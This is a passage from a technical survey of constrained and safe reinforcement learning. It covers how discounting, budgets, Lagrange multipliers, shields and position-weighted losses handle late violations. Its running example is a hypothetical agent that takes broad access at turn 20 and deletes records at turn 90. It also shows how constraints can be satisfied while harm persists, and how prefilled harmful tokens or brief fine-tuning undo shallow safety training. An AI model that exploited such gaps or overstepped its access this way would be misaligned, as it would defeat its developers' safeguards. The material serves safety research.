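*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) sets a separate limit for each starting state. The paper illustrates the need for this with a car that must brake for an obstacle. A car traveling at 20 m/s with a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s² needs 40 meters to stop, so no policy can make it safe if it starts 30 meters away. The method trains a network to set the penalty weight for each starting state. The weight keeps growing for states that no policy can make safe, which lets developers identify them. The paper reports fewer violations and higher rewards than earlier methods on several simulated tasks.

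They also argue in theory that separate limits give at least as much reward as an overall limit, but when every start can be made safe, the best policy under separate limits cannot earn more, because any policy that meets all the separate limits also meets the overall one. The higher rewards in their experiments must therefore come from better training. The separate limits still discount the cost, so at γ = 0.99 a limit of 0.1 for each task would permit a deletion at turn 90 in 25% of each task's episodes.

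For a language model, the starting state is the prompt. Rectified Policy Optimization, which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2024, limits the cost for every prompt in this way. Cost models for language models often give safe responses negative scores, so when costs are averaged, very cautious answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others. The method prevents this by penalizing only the part of each cost above zero. It deals with single responses, so it does not test delayed harm.

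Developers can also limit the expected cost at each turn. If it must stay below 0.001, the agent can delete the records at turn 90 in at most one episode in a thousand. This limit keeps the expected total over 100 turns below 0.1, but when all the harm comes at one turn, it is a hundred times stricter than limiting the total to 0.1. But a limit of 0.1 at every turn would allow an average of ten violations per episode.

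Discounting has no effect on such limits. Gattami (2019) makes this point in *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* for limits that must hold at every step, since multiplying both sides of the inequality by γᵗ leaves the permitted actions unchanged. Gattami also proves that a learning algorithm can find the best policy under such limits when there are finitely many states and actions, but notes that an agent that does not know the limits beforehand will inevitably violate some while learning.

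In practice, the penalty that enforces the limit can itself be discounted. Gattami's starting formula adds a weighted penalty at each step to the discounted reward. The weight can offset any discount if it can grow without bound, but if developers cap it, a violation 70 turns after the decision that enabled it counts for only γ⁷⁰ of its penalty at that decision.

### Almost-sure limits and the remaining budget

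Even for a single task, an expected limit lets good episodes make up for bad ones. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) gives a small example. At each step an agent can stop or collect 1 and continue, and its total should be at most 1. Ideally it would collect once and then stop, but an agent that sees only the current state cannot tell whether it has already collected. Under an expected limit, its best policy is to continue with a fixed probability at each step. With γ = 0.99, it collects nothing in half of its episodes and exceeds the limit in a quarter.

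Adding the amount already spent to the state lets the agent tell these situations apart. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use this to enforce a limit on the total cost in every episode. The state includes a remaining budget z, which starts at d and changes after each turn:

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ

The agent receives its ordinary reward until z falls below zero, when a large penalty n replaces it. The method changes only the environment, so developers can combine it with almost any training algorithm. Sootla and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the solution approaches that of a problem with infinite penalties, which rules out any policy that might exceed the budget. They report that the method outperforms its competitors on simulated tasks when staying within the budget is very important.

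Dividing by γ keeps the update the same at every turn, but it makes an unused budget grow. Suppose d = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, so that a deletion at turn 0 exceeds the budget. If nothing happens before turn 90, z grows to 1.24 and a deletion fits within it. The agent could delete the records at turn 90 in every episode and still satisfy the almost-sure limit. With γ = 1, the budget would stay at 0.5 and the deletion would exceed it. A budget of zero also avoids the problem, because it stays at zero when divided by γ.

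With a finite n, a late violation can also incur a smaller total penalty. If the check uses the budget left after each action, the agent incurs the penalty on the turn of the violation and on every later turn. A deletion at turn 0 then brings 100 penalties, while one at turn 90 brings only ten. Both totals may deter the agent if n is large, but a value of n that deters violations early in an episode may be too small to deter them near the end.

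Moghimi and Ávila Pires raise several objections to Sauté RL. The penalty is the same for a slight excess and a large one, so an agent that has already exceeded the budget has little reason to limit the damage. Because the penalty replaces the reward, a single critic has to learn both, and changing n makes its estimates wrong. They also argue that dynamic programming, the method behind most critics, cannot optimize an all-or-nothing limit in endless, discounted tasks.

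They describe an alternative by Jiang and colleagues (2024), which penalizes an excess in proportion to its cost and divides the penalty by γᵗ. This exactly cancels the discount measured from the start of the episode, but the usual policy update omits the matching factor of γᵗ, as an earlier section explained. Late violations would therefore count for more than early ones. At γ = 0.99, the penalty for a deletion at turn 90 would be multiplied by 2.47 in the update for that turn and by 1.22 in the update for turn 20. At γ = 0.95, the factors would be 101 and 2.8.

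Moghimi and Ávila Pires's method, UCP, keeps reward and cost separate. A critic predicts the whole distribution of future cost, and the constraint limits the expected amount by which the total exceeds the budget, so being far under budget in one episode cannot offset going over in another. The running total in the state is undiscounted because this matches the limit that the developers care about and does not inflate early costs. With the discounted update at γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at the first step would count as more than 23,000 after 1,000 steps. A version of UCP with the discounted total performed much worse than all the others they tested.

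The table shows the safety costs and task return measured in simulation for a car driving to a series of goals, with a cost budget of 25 per episode.

| Constraint | Running total in the state | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | No | 19.2 | 29.2% | 36.7 |
| Expected cost | Yes | 21.1 | 32.6% | 36.8 |
| Expected excess, one budget in training | Yes | 2.9 | 0.7% | 30.1 |
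| Expected excess, many budgets in training (UCP) | Yes | 11.0 | 9.4% | 33.3 |

With a limit on expected cost, the agents stayed under budget on average but exceeded it in about three episodes out of ten. Adding the running total did not help by itself, but limiting the excess did, though it reduced return somewhat. UCP also achieved higher return than all the baselines, including Sauté RL, on all 16 navigation tasks while meeting the limit on expected cost. However, its critic still discounts future costs, so a distant violation counts for less until the agent gets close to it.

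Ji and colleagues (2025) apply a remaining budget to language models in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. Their method tracks the budget as the model generates text and heavily penalizes continuations that exceed it, without retraining the model. The guarantee depends on a cost model that scores the text, and the method handles single responses. For an agent, it would also need to predict the effect of a tool call before running it, because discarding a bad continuation does not restore records that the call has already deleted.

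### Blocking actions with the remaining budget

The remaining budget can also set a limit for each turn. Wachi and colleagues show that limiting the total cost is equivalent to requiring that each turn's cost fit within the budget left at that point. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, spreads the remaining budget over the remaining turns:

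threshold = remaining budget / remaining turns

A shield, a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out, replaces any action whose predicted cost is above a threshold. It lowers the threshold in dense or changing traffic.

The paper describes the shield as becoming stricter as the agent uses its budget. But if the agent uses none of it, the threshold rises. With a budget of 0.1 over 100 turns, the threshold starts at 0.001, reaches 0.01 at turn 90 and 0.1 at turn 99. The shield would block an action with a 0.5% risk of deletion early on but allow it during the last 20 turns. A fixed threshold of 0.001 would apply the same limit at every turn.

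In four simulated driving tasks, the shield cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. This measures safety directly, but it compares the shield only with no shield, so it does not show that the changing threshold is better than a fixed one. The method also requires an action's cost to be known in advance and a safe alternative to be available. It might stop the deletion, but it would not stop the agent from taking broad access unless the cost function assigned a cost to that access.

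### Limits on the worst future cost

Reachability methods, which come from control theory, replace the sum of future costs with the worst one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, use a safety signal ℓ that is positive when a state is unsafe. The value of a state is the highest signal the agent will ever encounter from there:

V(sₜ) = max(ℓ(sₜ), V(sₜ₊₁))

In the running example, let ℓ be 1 when the agent deletes the records and −1 on every other turn. If the agent is certain to delete them at turn 90, the value at turn 20 is 1, the same as at turn 90, so the delay has no effect. The positive value at turn 20 correctly indicates that the agent is heading for a violation.

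This equation is not a contraction, however. A critic that wrongly predicted a value of 5 everywhere would satisfy it. Fisac and colleagues (2019) therefore reintroduced a discount factor, as Chen and colleagues explain:

V(sₜ) = (1 − γ)ℓ(sₜ) + γ max(ℓ(sₜ), V(sₜ₊₁))

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same reason for the discount in a version that also accounts for worst-case disturbances.

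Discounting weakens the warning at earlier turns. The value k turns before the deletion is 2γᵏ − 1, which at γ = 0.99 becomes negative 69 turns before the deletion. The enabling decision, at turn 20, comes 70 turns before the deletion and has a value of −0.01, so the method would classify the agent as safe at that point. The value at turn 20 would be 0.86 at γ = 0.999 and −0.94 at γ = 0.95. It also depends on the scale of ℓ. If ℓ were −0.1 on safe turns instead of −1, the value at turn 20 would be 0.44 at γ = 0.99, and the warning would remain.

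Developers can raise γ toward 1 during training, but the updates then lose their stabilizing effect. Learning is also slow. Each update passes information back only one step, so information about the deletion takes 70 updates to reach turn 20.

Chen and colleagues address both problems by looking ahead a random number of steps. They take the worst signal over those steps and, with a probability that shrinks as the look-ahead grows, also include the critic's estimate for the state they reach. The parameter λ sets the average look-ahead, which is 100 steps at λ = 0.99. A second parameter, δ, controls how often the critic's estimate is included, and any δ below 1 makes the update a contraction. The value can therefore approach the undiscounted one as λ rises while the update remains stable. With both parameters at 0.99, the value at turn 20 in the running example is 0.68, so the warning is still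 present at that turn.

They tested the method on simulated and real humanoid robots that had to keep their balance and avoid collisions. It identified unsafe states and estimated safety margins significantly better than the one-step method. These experiments measured how well a critic predicts violations by a fixed policy, but did not test whether training with the critic makes a policy safer.

Other work has tried different ways to keep the undiscounted meaning. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) observes that some discounted methods became contractions only by changing what the value means. It proposes an update that does not move the boundary between safe and unsafe states, and its numerical results closely match exact solutions. This matters in practice because the actions that look best with discounting may conflict with the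 best ones without it, according to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of these methods.

Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, turn the worst cost back into a sum, which ordinary training algorithms can handle. They assign a cost only when a violation is worse than every earlier one in the episode, and the cost is the increase over the previous worst. A violation of 0.4 at turn 50 followed by one of 1 at turn 90 would produce costs of 0.4 and 0.6. The total always equals the worst violation, and they leave it undiscounted so its timing makes no difference. On simulated tasks in which several robots carry a load together, their agents safely completed 1.6 to 5.1 times as many deliveries as agents trained with other constrained methods. But the method also divides the blame for each violation among the robots, so the gain may not come from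 the undiscounted cost.

Limiting the worst cost has two drawbacks for an agent like the one in the running example. First, once the agent has deleted one set of records, deleting nine more does not raise the maximum, so the constraint gives it no reason to stop. Second, if the critic averages over the agent's random choices, rare harm barely changes the value. An agent that deletes the records in 1% of episodes has a value of −0.98 even without discounting, which looks almost perfectly safe. The value becomes positive only when a deletion is more likely than not, so developers who want to catch rare harm would need a threshold well below zero.

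## Separate cost critics and Lagrange multipliers

PPO-Lagrangian enforces a limit on expected cost by adding a Lagrange multiplier and a separate cost critic to PPO. Many papers write the multiplier as λ, but μ avoids confusion with the decay parameter in GAE.

### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

The cost critic V_C(s) estimates the future cost from a state, just as the reward critic V_R(s) estimates the future reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that training should make an action less likely when its cost advantage, A_C = Q_C − V_C, is positive, whereas a positive reward advantage should make it more likely.

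OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, runs each iteration in roughly this order:

1. The agent completes a batch of episodes, and the code records a reward and a cost at every step.
2. GAE turns these into two advantages per step, A_R and A_C, using the two critics.
3. The code takes the mean total cost per episode, J_C, and moves the multiplier. In the simplest version, μ becomes max(0, μ + η(J_C − d)), where d is the budget and η is a learning rate.
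4. The code combines the advantages as A = (A_R − μA_C)/(1 + μ), and the policy takes PPO's usual clipped steps.
5. Both critics fit the new data.

The running example here uses the first section's invented probabilities, a budget of 0.001 deletions per episode, accurate critics and no discounting. The agent always completes the task, so A_R is 0 everywhere. The cost advantage is +0.5 for the deletion and +0.3 for taking the broad access. With μ = 1, the combined advantages are −0.25 and −0.15. The measured cost of 0.2 is far above the budget, so μ keeps rising. At μ = 9, the combined advantages are −0.45 and −0.27.

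Dividing by 1 + μ keeps the updates from growing with the multiplier. With this scaling, raising μ from 1 to 9 increases the weight on cost only from 0.5 to 0.9 and reduces the weight on reward from 0.5 to 0.1.

### What a separate critic changes

With exact critics and the same γ and λ for both signals, separating the critics makes no difference, because returns are additive and A_R − μA_C equals the advantage that a single critic would give for the reward r − μc. Separate critics help because real critics are inexact and because cost can then be treated differently from reward.

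A separate cost critic reduces noise because it learns from data that exclude the task reward. In the earlier example of rare deletions, detecting the effect of broad access took about 35,000 episodes using the average return, but takes only about 1,000 using cost alone. The cost critic also doesn't have to relearn anything when μ changes.

Developers can also give the cost its own γ and λ. For example, they could keep γ = 0.99 for the reward and set γ = λ = 1 for the cost.

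The choice matters a lot at turn 20. The table shows the average cost advantage of taking the broad access, with one step per turn. The last column assumes a cost critic whose estimates don't change after the access, as in the earlier discussion of GAE.

| Settings for cost | Accurate cost critic | Cost critic that doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, λ = 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| γ = 1, λ = 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.008 |
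| γ = 0.99, λ = 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.004 |

The bottom row is the usual case. *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation for SafePO, another open-source library, lists γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 for both reward and cost. With these settings, a separate cost critic gives a late penalty less weight the further it is from the action, just as a reward critic does.

### Which costs the budget counts

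Much of this practice goes back to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks with separate reward and cost signals. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the accompanying paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, defines both the objective and the constraint as undiscounted sums over an episode. The cost is 1 at every step with an unsafe contact, episodes last 1,000 steps, and the cost budget is 25 per episode.

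They give no discount factor for the cost critic. SafePO, a later library, also uses a budget of 25. It updates the multiplier from the total cost of each episode, while its critics discount at 0.99. OmniSafe, another later library, also passes the mean episode cost to the multiplier. A violation therefore counts in full toward the budget whenever it happens, but the policy update discounts it.

This is better than the discounted limit in the previous section, which an agent could meet by delaying its deletions. Here a deletion at turn 90 raises μ as much as one at turn 5. But μ affects the policy only through the discounted cost advantage. In the earlier variant with a quick gain of 0.6, μ therefore has to rise about as high as a fixed penalty would, to 1.2 at γ = 0.99 and about 22 at γ = 0.95, instead of just over 0.6.

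Unlike a fixed penalty, μ can be used without knowing the delay in advance, because it rises until the deletions stop. But the same μ also applies to violations that follow an action immediately. At μ = 22, the agent would turn down an action that earns 1 and carries a 5% risk of an immediate violation, because the expected penalty is 1.1 instead of the 0.03 it would be at the correct weight of 0.6.

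As in the first section, the agent may also learn to leave the records alone but keep taking broad access. The measured cost then falls below the budget and μ stops rising.

The mismatch is a bigger problem for constrained policy optimization (CPO), which uses the cost advantage to forecast how an update will change the total cost. Zhang and Ross call this framework problematic when the constraint is undiscounted. If an update raises the rate of broad access from 40% to 50%, and half the agents with access delete the records, the true increase is 0.05 deletions per episode, but the forecast using advantages discounted at 0.99 is about 0.025.

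*Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) handles the mismatch by converting the budget into the critic's discounted units, because its policy loss compares the two directly. PPO-Lagrangian does not compare them in its policy loss. Its problem is the weak signal at early steps, which converting the budget would not strengthen.

### PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues argue for constraints because developers cannot work out which penalty produces the safety level they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They also point out that once a safety requirement is met, lowering the cost further brings no benefit.

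Their benchmark has 18 constrained environments, in which three kinds of robot have to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. They compared ordinary PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both and with CPO, which calculates the penalty coefficient from scratch at every update. The table gives averages over all the environments, relative to PPO. "Excess cost" is the amount by which the final policy exceeds the budget.

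| Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess but lost most of the return. With the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned almost nothing. CPO kept more of the return because it failed to meet the constraint in nearly every environment. Ray and colleagues attribute this failure to approximation errors. Their results contradicted the paper that introduced CPO, in which CPO did better than a Lagrangian method.

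These are direct measurements of safety, although each comes from three training runs with hand-tuned settings. They provide little evidence about late penalties, because a robot that drives into a hazard is penalized on every step it stays there and could usually have avoided it by turning just a few steps earlier.

### Oscillation and PID control

According to *Constrained Flow Policy Updates*, the cost tends to swing around the budget because the multiplier μ adds up past violations. μ rises as long as the cost is over budget, so it peaks just as the cost comes down to the budget. The excessive weight then pushes the cost well below the budget, and μ falls until violations return. For a rare and serious harm, each swing could mean another burst of deletions.

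The multiplier's learning rate affects how bad this gets. SafePO uses Adam, an optimizer that keeps each step close to a set size, here 0.035. Starting from 0.001, μ takes roughly 29 updates above budget to reach 1, however far the agent exceeds the budget. A similar number of batches below budget can bring it back to zero. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a large starting value or learning rate can lead to low reward, and a small one to violations. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which trains one critic per constraint, found that very frequent multiplier updates on data from older policies caused significant overshoot.

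PID control, borrowed from engineering, sets the multiplier from three terms. With e = J_C − d,

μ = max(0, K_P e + K_I Σe + K_D Δ)

The sum Σe accumulates past violations, as before. The term K_P e is proportional to the current excess, so it falls to zero as soon as the cost comes down to the budget. Δ is the latest increase in cost (zero if the cost fell), so the third term raises μ while the cost is rising, even before the agent exceeds the budget.

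Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared ways of setting the multiplier on four navigation and four speed-limit tasks from Safety Gym's successor. They first trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to map the trade-off between return and cost. They then compared the best fixed value for each budget with the simple update and the PID update, at two budgets per task and with ten runs each. Counting the cases in their results where the average cost stayed within budget gives:

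| Multiplier | Within budget, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Best fixed value | 9 |
| Simple update | 12 |
| PID update | 9 |

Some misses were tiny, such as 25.35 against a budget of 25, but on one navigation task with a budget of 10, the PID version averaged 27.5. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best and that the ranking depends on both the budget and the task. They set the derivative gain to zero and used a single setting for the other two gains, so this is a limited test of PID control.

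The variation between runs matters at least as much for safety. On a running task with a budget of 25, the PID version averaged 16.8 with a standard deviation of 28.3, so some runs must have gone well over budget. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need, which seems sensible for a developer who will deploy a single trained model.

### Rare costs

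A budget of one deletion per thousand episodes is hard to enforce because the deletion rate is hard to measure. If the true rate is exactly 0.001, about 77% of batches of 256 episodes contain no deletion, and a batch with one deletion shows a rate of almost 0.004. Estimating the rate with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 100,000 episodes. The proportional and derivative terms of a PID controller react to each new measurement, so with costs this rare they would mostly react to sampling noise.

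False alarms can make a cost budget impossible to meet. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless episodes, the measured cost can never fall to a budget of 0.1%. The multiplier then rises without limit, the weight on the task reward shrinks toward zero, and the agent gets no safer. Developers need to know the monitor's false-alarm rate before choosing the budget.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) works out what the multiplier does guarantee. In simplified form, each update raises μ by at least η(J_C − d). Adding up K updates from μ₀ to μ_K gives

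average J_C − d ≤ (μ_K − μ₀) / (ηK)

So if μ grows more slowly than the number of updates, the average cost over training eventually meets the budget. Suppose μ rises from 0 to 10 over 10,000 updates with η = 0.035. The average cost then exceeds the budget by at most 0.029, which is negligible for a budget of 25 but 29 times a budget of 0.001.

The bound covers the average over all of training and doesn't limit how many episodes contain violations. In Safety Gym, an agent with 250 unsafe steps in one episode out of ten and none in the others would meet the budget of 25. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* also gives a one-step example in which the cost predictor fails to identify an unsafe action. No change to the policy appears to lower the cost, so the policy stays unsafe and the multiplier grows forever. The same could happen at turn 20 if the cost critic fails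 to link broad access to the deletion, because a larger μ has no effect when the cost advantage it multiplies is zero.

### Multipliers that depend on the state

A single multiplier applies the same penalty weight to violations in every state, so the agent will still commit any violation whose added reward exceeds the weighted penalty. The penalty can therefore fail to deter violations late in an episode, even without discounting.

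Suppose the budget is 0.1 violations per episode. At turn 5 of every episode, the agent can gain 0.5 by reading a file it has no permission to read. At turn 90, in one episode out of ten, it can gain 3 by deleting records. Any multiplier μ between 0.5 and 3 prevents the early violations but not the deletions. That leaves exactly 0.1 violations per episode, which meets the budget, so μ stops rising. If turn 90 had its own, stricter limit and its own multiplier, that multiplier would keep rising until it passed 3.

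*e-COP* (2024), a method for fixed-length episodes, comes close to this by giving every time step its own multipliers. An added quadratic term makes the penalty start before the agent reaches the limit. For a language-model agent, though, the turn number predicts danger poorly, since the same deletion might come at turn 60 in one episode and turn 90 in another.

The alternative is a network that computes the multiplier from the state. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for autonomous driving, includes such a network in its version of Feasible Actor-Critic. But as described earlier, that method's constraints distinguish only between starting states, not between turn 5 and turn 90 of the same task.

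*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) goes further by defining the multiplier for every state, with a cap so that it can't grow indefinitely. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) adds a cost critic and a multiplier network to PPO for driving, and interprets the multiplier as a measure of how safe a given state is. In the running example, a high multiplier right after turn 20 could warn developers about the access well before the agent deletes anything.

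Such networks are hard to train. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when the multiplier overshoots in one state, the network carries the error over to similar states, which makes the policy fluctuate more. The paper uses an augmented Lagrangian, a standard way to damp these swings, and trains the network by ordinary regression toward a target value. It reports better safety and return than earlier methods. Rare late violations would still be difficult, because the network would have few examples showing which states need a high multiplier.

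### Safe RLHF and CS-RLHF

Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) brought cost models and Lagrange multipliers to language models. One model scores how helpful a response is and another scores how harmful it is. PPO then maximizes average helpfulness while a multiplier keeps average harmfulness below a threshold.

The cost model scores the complete response, so the cost does not indicate which part was harmful. PPO code normally attaches such a score to the last token. For an agent, this would delay the penalty even for the deletion in turn 90. The end of turn 99 is 1,800 tokens after the end of turn 90, so with λ = 0.95 per token, a cost at the end of turn 99 has a direct weight of about 10⁻⁴⁰ at the end of turn 90. Attaching the cost to turn 90 would avoid this, but it requires a monitor that can identify the turn.

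Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty. They give several reasons. Tuning the multiplier is laborious and makes training unstable. Its guarantee also holds only on average over training, and while theory could in principle average the policies from all iterations, nobody can do this with a large model's parameters. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximizes

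J_R − w × max(0, J_C − d)

where J_R is the average helpfulness and w is the fixed weight. They prove that if rewards are at most R_max, a weight of R_max/ε keeps the average cost within ε of the threshold. (The proof needs the compliant policy's average reward to be at least zero. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the safe weight is twice as large.) With rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of one deletion per thousand episodes, w would have to be 1,000. In practice they choose a moderate weight by experiment.

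The formula still limits an average, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge. While that average is below the threshold, the penalty is zero, even for a harmful response.

They also replaced Safe RLHF's cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe. The original model learns partly from comparisons between pairs of responses, which can push a harmless response into the unsafe range just because the alternative was even safer. It also reacts to keywords. It rated only 94 of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF model as safe, although human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were safe. A multiplier based on such scores would mostly respond to false alarms.

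CS-RLHF's own cost model classified 106 of CS-RLHF's responses to 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into harmful answers, as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. Human judges saw a smaller gap. Over 1,172 prompts, they found CS-RLHF's response less harmful in 677 cases and Safe RLHF's in 455, with 40 ties. They also preferred CS-RLHF for helpfulness, by 602 to 503.

These comparisons change the cost model and the penalty together, and Pandit and colleagues leave separating their effects to future work. One experiment keeps the new cost model and changes only the weight. When the weight varied between 3 and 10 during training, many jailbreak responses remained unsafe. With a fixed weight of 30, all responses were safe, but many became much less helpful. Since the fixed weight was also at least three times as large, its size may explain the result, rather than its being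 fixed. These experiments all use single responses, where a cost cannot arrive many turns late.

### A service agent with a PID-controlled multiplier

*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a multiplier to multi-turn conversations. The agent handles complaints about food deliveries from simulated customers, in at most 15 rounds. It can calm a customer down by issuing a voucher, but should do so in fewer than 30% of conversations. Vouchers are a business cost, not a safety violation, but the training problem is similar.

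The method uses GRPO and has no cost critic. Each turn's score is the customer's final satisfaction plus a rating of that turn, minus μ if the agent issues a voucher on that turn. The code adds these terms before normalizing, an order that distorted the multiplier's effect in the Constrained GRPO experiments. A PID controller adjusts μ, but its formula adds all three PID terms to the previous μ. The proportional term therefore accumulates across updates and the integral term accumulates twice, which could bring back some of the overshoot that PID control is meant to prevent.

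Without a cost penalty, an agent using a 7-billion-parameter model issued vouchers in 38.8% of conversations with the harder set of customers. The rate fell to 34.5% with a simpler update of μ and 30.8% with the PID controller. A fixed penalty lowered it to 24.6% but gave the lowest satisfaction of the four, 2.52 out of 5 compared with 2.74 for PID. Gao and colleagues regard the fixed penalty as too strict, which makes sense for vouchers because they please customers. For deletions, the fixed penalty would be the better choice because it was the only version that stayed under the limit. The PID version also reached 34.6% on the easier set, while a 14-billion-parameter model stayed below 30% on both. Each result comes from three tests with 80 simulated customers.

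The penalty applies only to the turn on which the agent issues the voucher. In one of the paper's example conversations, the agent offers a voucher, the customer accepts, and the agent issues it on its next turn. The offer made the voucher almost inevitable, but only the later turn is penalized. In the running example, the same design would penalize the deletion at turn 90 in full but would not penalize taking the broad access at turn 20.

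## Weighting the safety loss by position

Developers can also change how much a late violation counts by giving the safety loss a different weight at each position. Most research on position concerns chat models that write a single response, so a position is a token and a violation is harmful text.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of models with and without safety training at each position in a set of harmful answers. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so safety training had mainly changed how a response begins.

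A safe beginning is often enough to make the whole response safe. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

The weakness appears when a response has begun harmfully. Qi and colleagues started responses with tokens from a harmful answer and checked whether the model recovered. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful output in 42.1% of cases after five such tokens and in 57.0% after 40.

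They point out that reinforcement learning scores only the responses a model generates itself. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so training can rarely penalize what would follow one.

Their remedy was to train on recovery examples. Each of 256 examples contained a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. In half the cases k was 0, and in the rest it was between 1 and 100. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples, mixed with ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. The share of harmful responses fell in every test:

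| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens at the start | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens at the start | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Worst of many sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary requests slipped from 51.8% to 49.5%.

### Protecting the first tokens

Qi and colleagues' position-dependent loss has a different purpose, which is to keep later fine-tuning from undoing safety training. Six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples had raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens. For a training example with tokens yₜ, the new loss is

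−Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ dₜ), where dₜ = log πθ(yₜ) − log π_aligned(yₜ)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), π_aligned is the model before fine-tuning, and both probabilities depend on the preceding text. The constant βₜ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the original at position t. At each position, the gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by 2σ(−βₜdₜ). This weight starts at 1 and falls as the token becomes more probable. After a twentyfold rise in probability (dₜ ≈ 3), the weight is 0.005 at βₜ = 2 but 0.85 at βₜ = 0.1.

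They set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. They then compared this schedule with uniform values:

| Constraint | Harmful responses after fine-tuning on harmful examples | Accuracy after fine-tuning on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| Strong on the first five tokens | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| βₜ = 0.1 everywhere | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| βₜ = 0.5 everywhere | 7.2% | 34.8% |
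| βₜ = 2 everywhere | 0.5% | 2.1% |

A strong constraint at every position kept the model safe but stopped it from learning the new task. The schedule also needed a gradual increase in the learning rate over the first ten steps. Without that increase, 29.1% of responses were harmful.

This schedule protects existing safety behavior but does not extend it to later tokens, so it would do little for an agent whose harmful act comes at turn 90.

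The start of a response remains important in newer reasoning models. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports a sharp drop in safety at the first generated token and counters it by inserting a trained token there. The same kind of token worked much less well at the start of the user's prompt.

Other recent methods weight by content instead of position. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) constrains the vocabulary words that matter most for safety, and *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) treats a model's reasoning and its final response separately.

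### Young's gradient analysis

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) explains the pattern mathematically. The analysis assumes a function that scores the harm of every complete response from 0 to 1, and it has four steps.

1. The conditional expected harm, hₜ, is the average harm of all responses that begin with the first t tokens, if the current model writes the rest.
2. Token t changes this expectation by Δₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁. The average change over the model's possible choices of token is zero, because hₜ₋₁ already averages over them.
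3. The policy gradient multiplies the response's harm by the gradient of each token's log-probability. Changes in expected harm before token t do not depend on that token, and changes after it average to zero whichever token the model chose. Only Δₜ remains, which gives

 ∇θ E[Harm] = Σₜ E[ Cov(hₜ, ∇θ log Pθ(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎)) ]

The covariance is over the possible choices of token t, given the text so far. It is large when the choice strongly affects expected harm. If the first k tokens determine the harm score, hₜ is the same for every later choice, so the covariance is zero. Young calls the smallest such k the harm horizon. Positions beyond it receive no gradient from the harm term.

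For example, suppose a model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time and its first token always reveals whether it will. Expected harm starts at 0.1, moves to 1 or 0 at the first token, and stays there. The whole safety gradient then acts on the first token.

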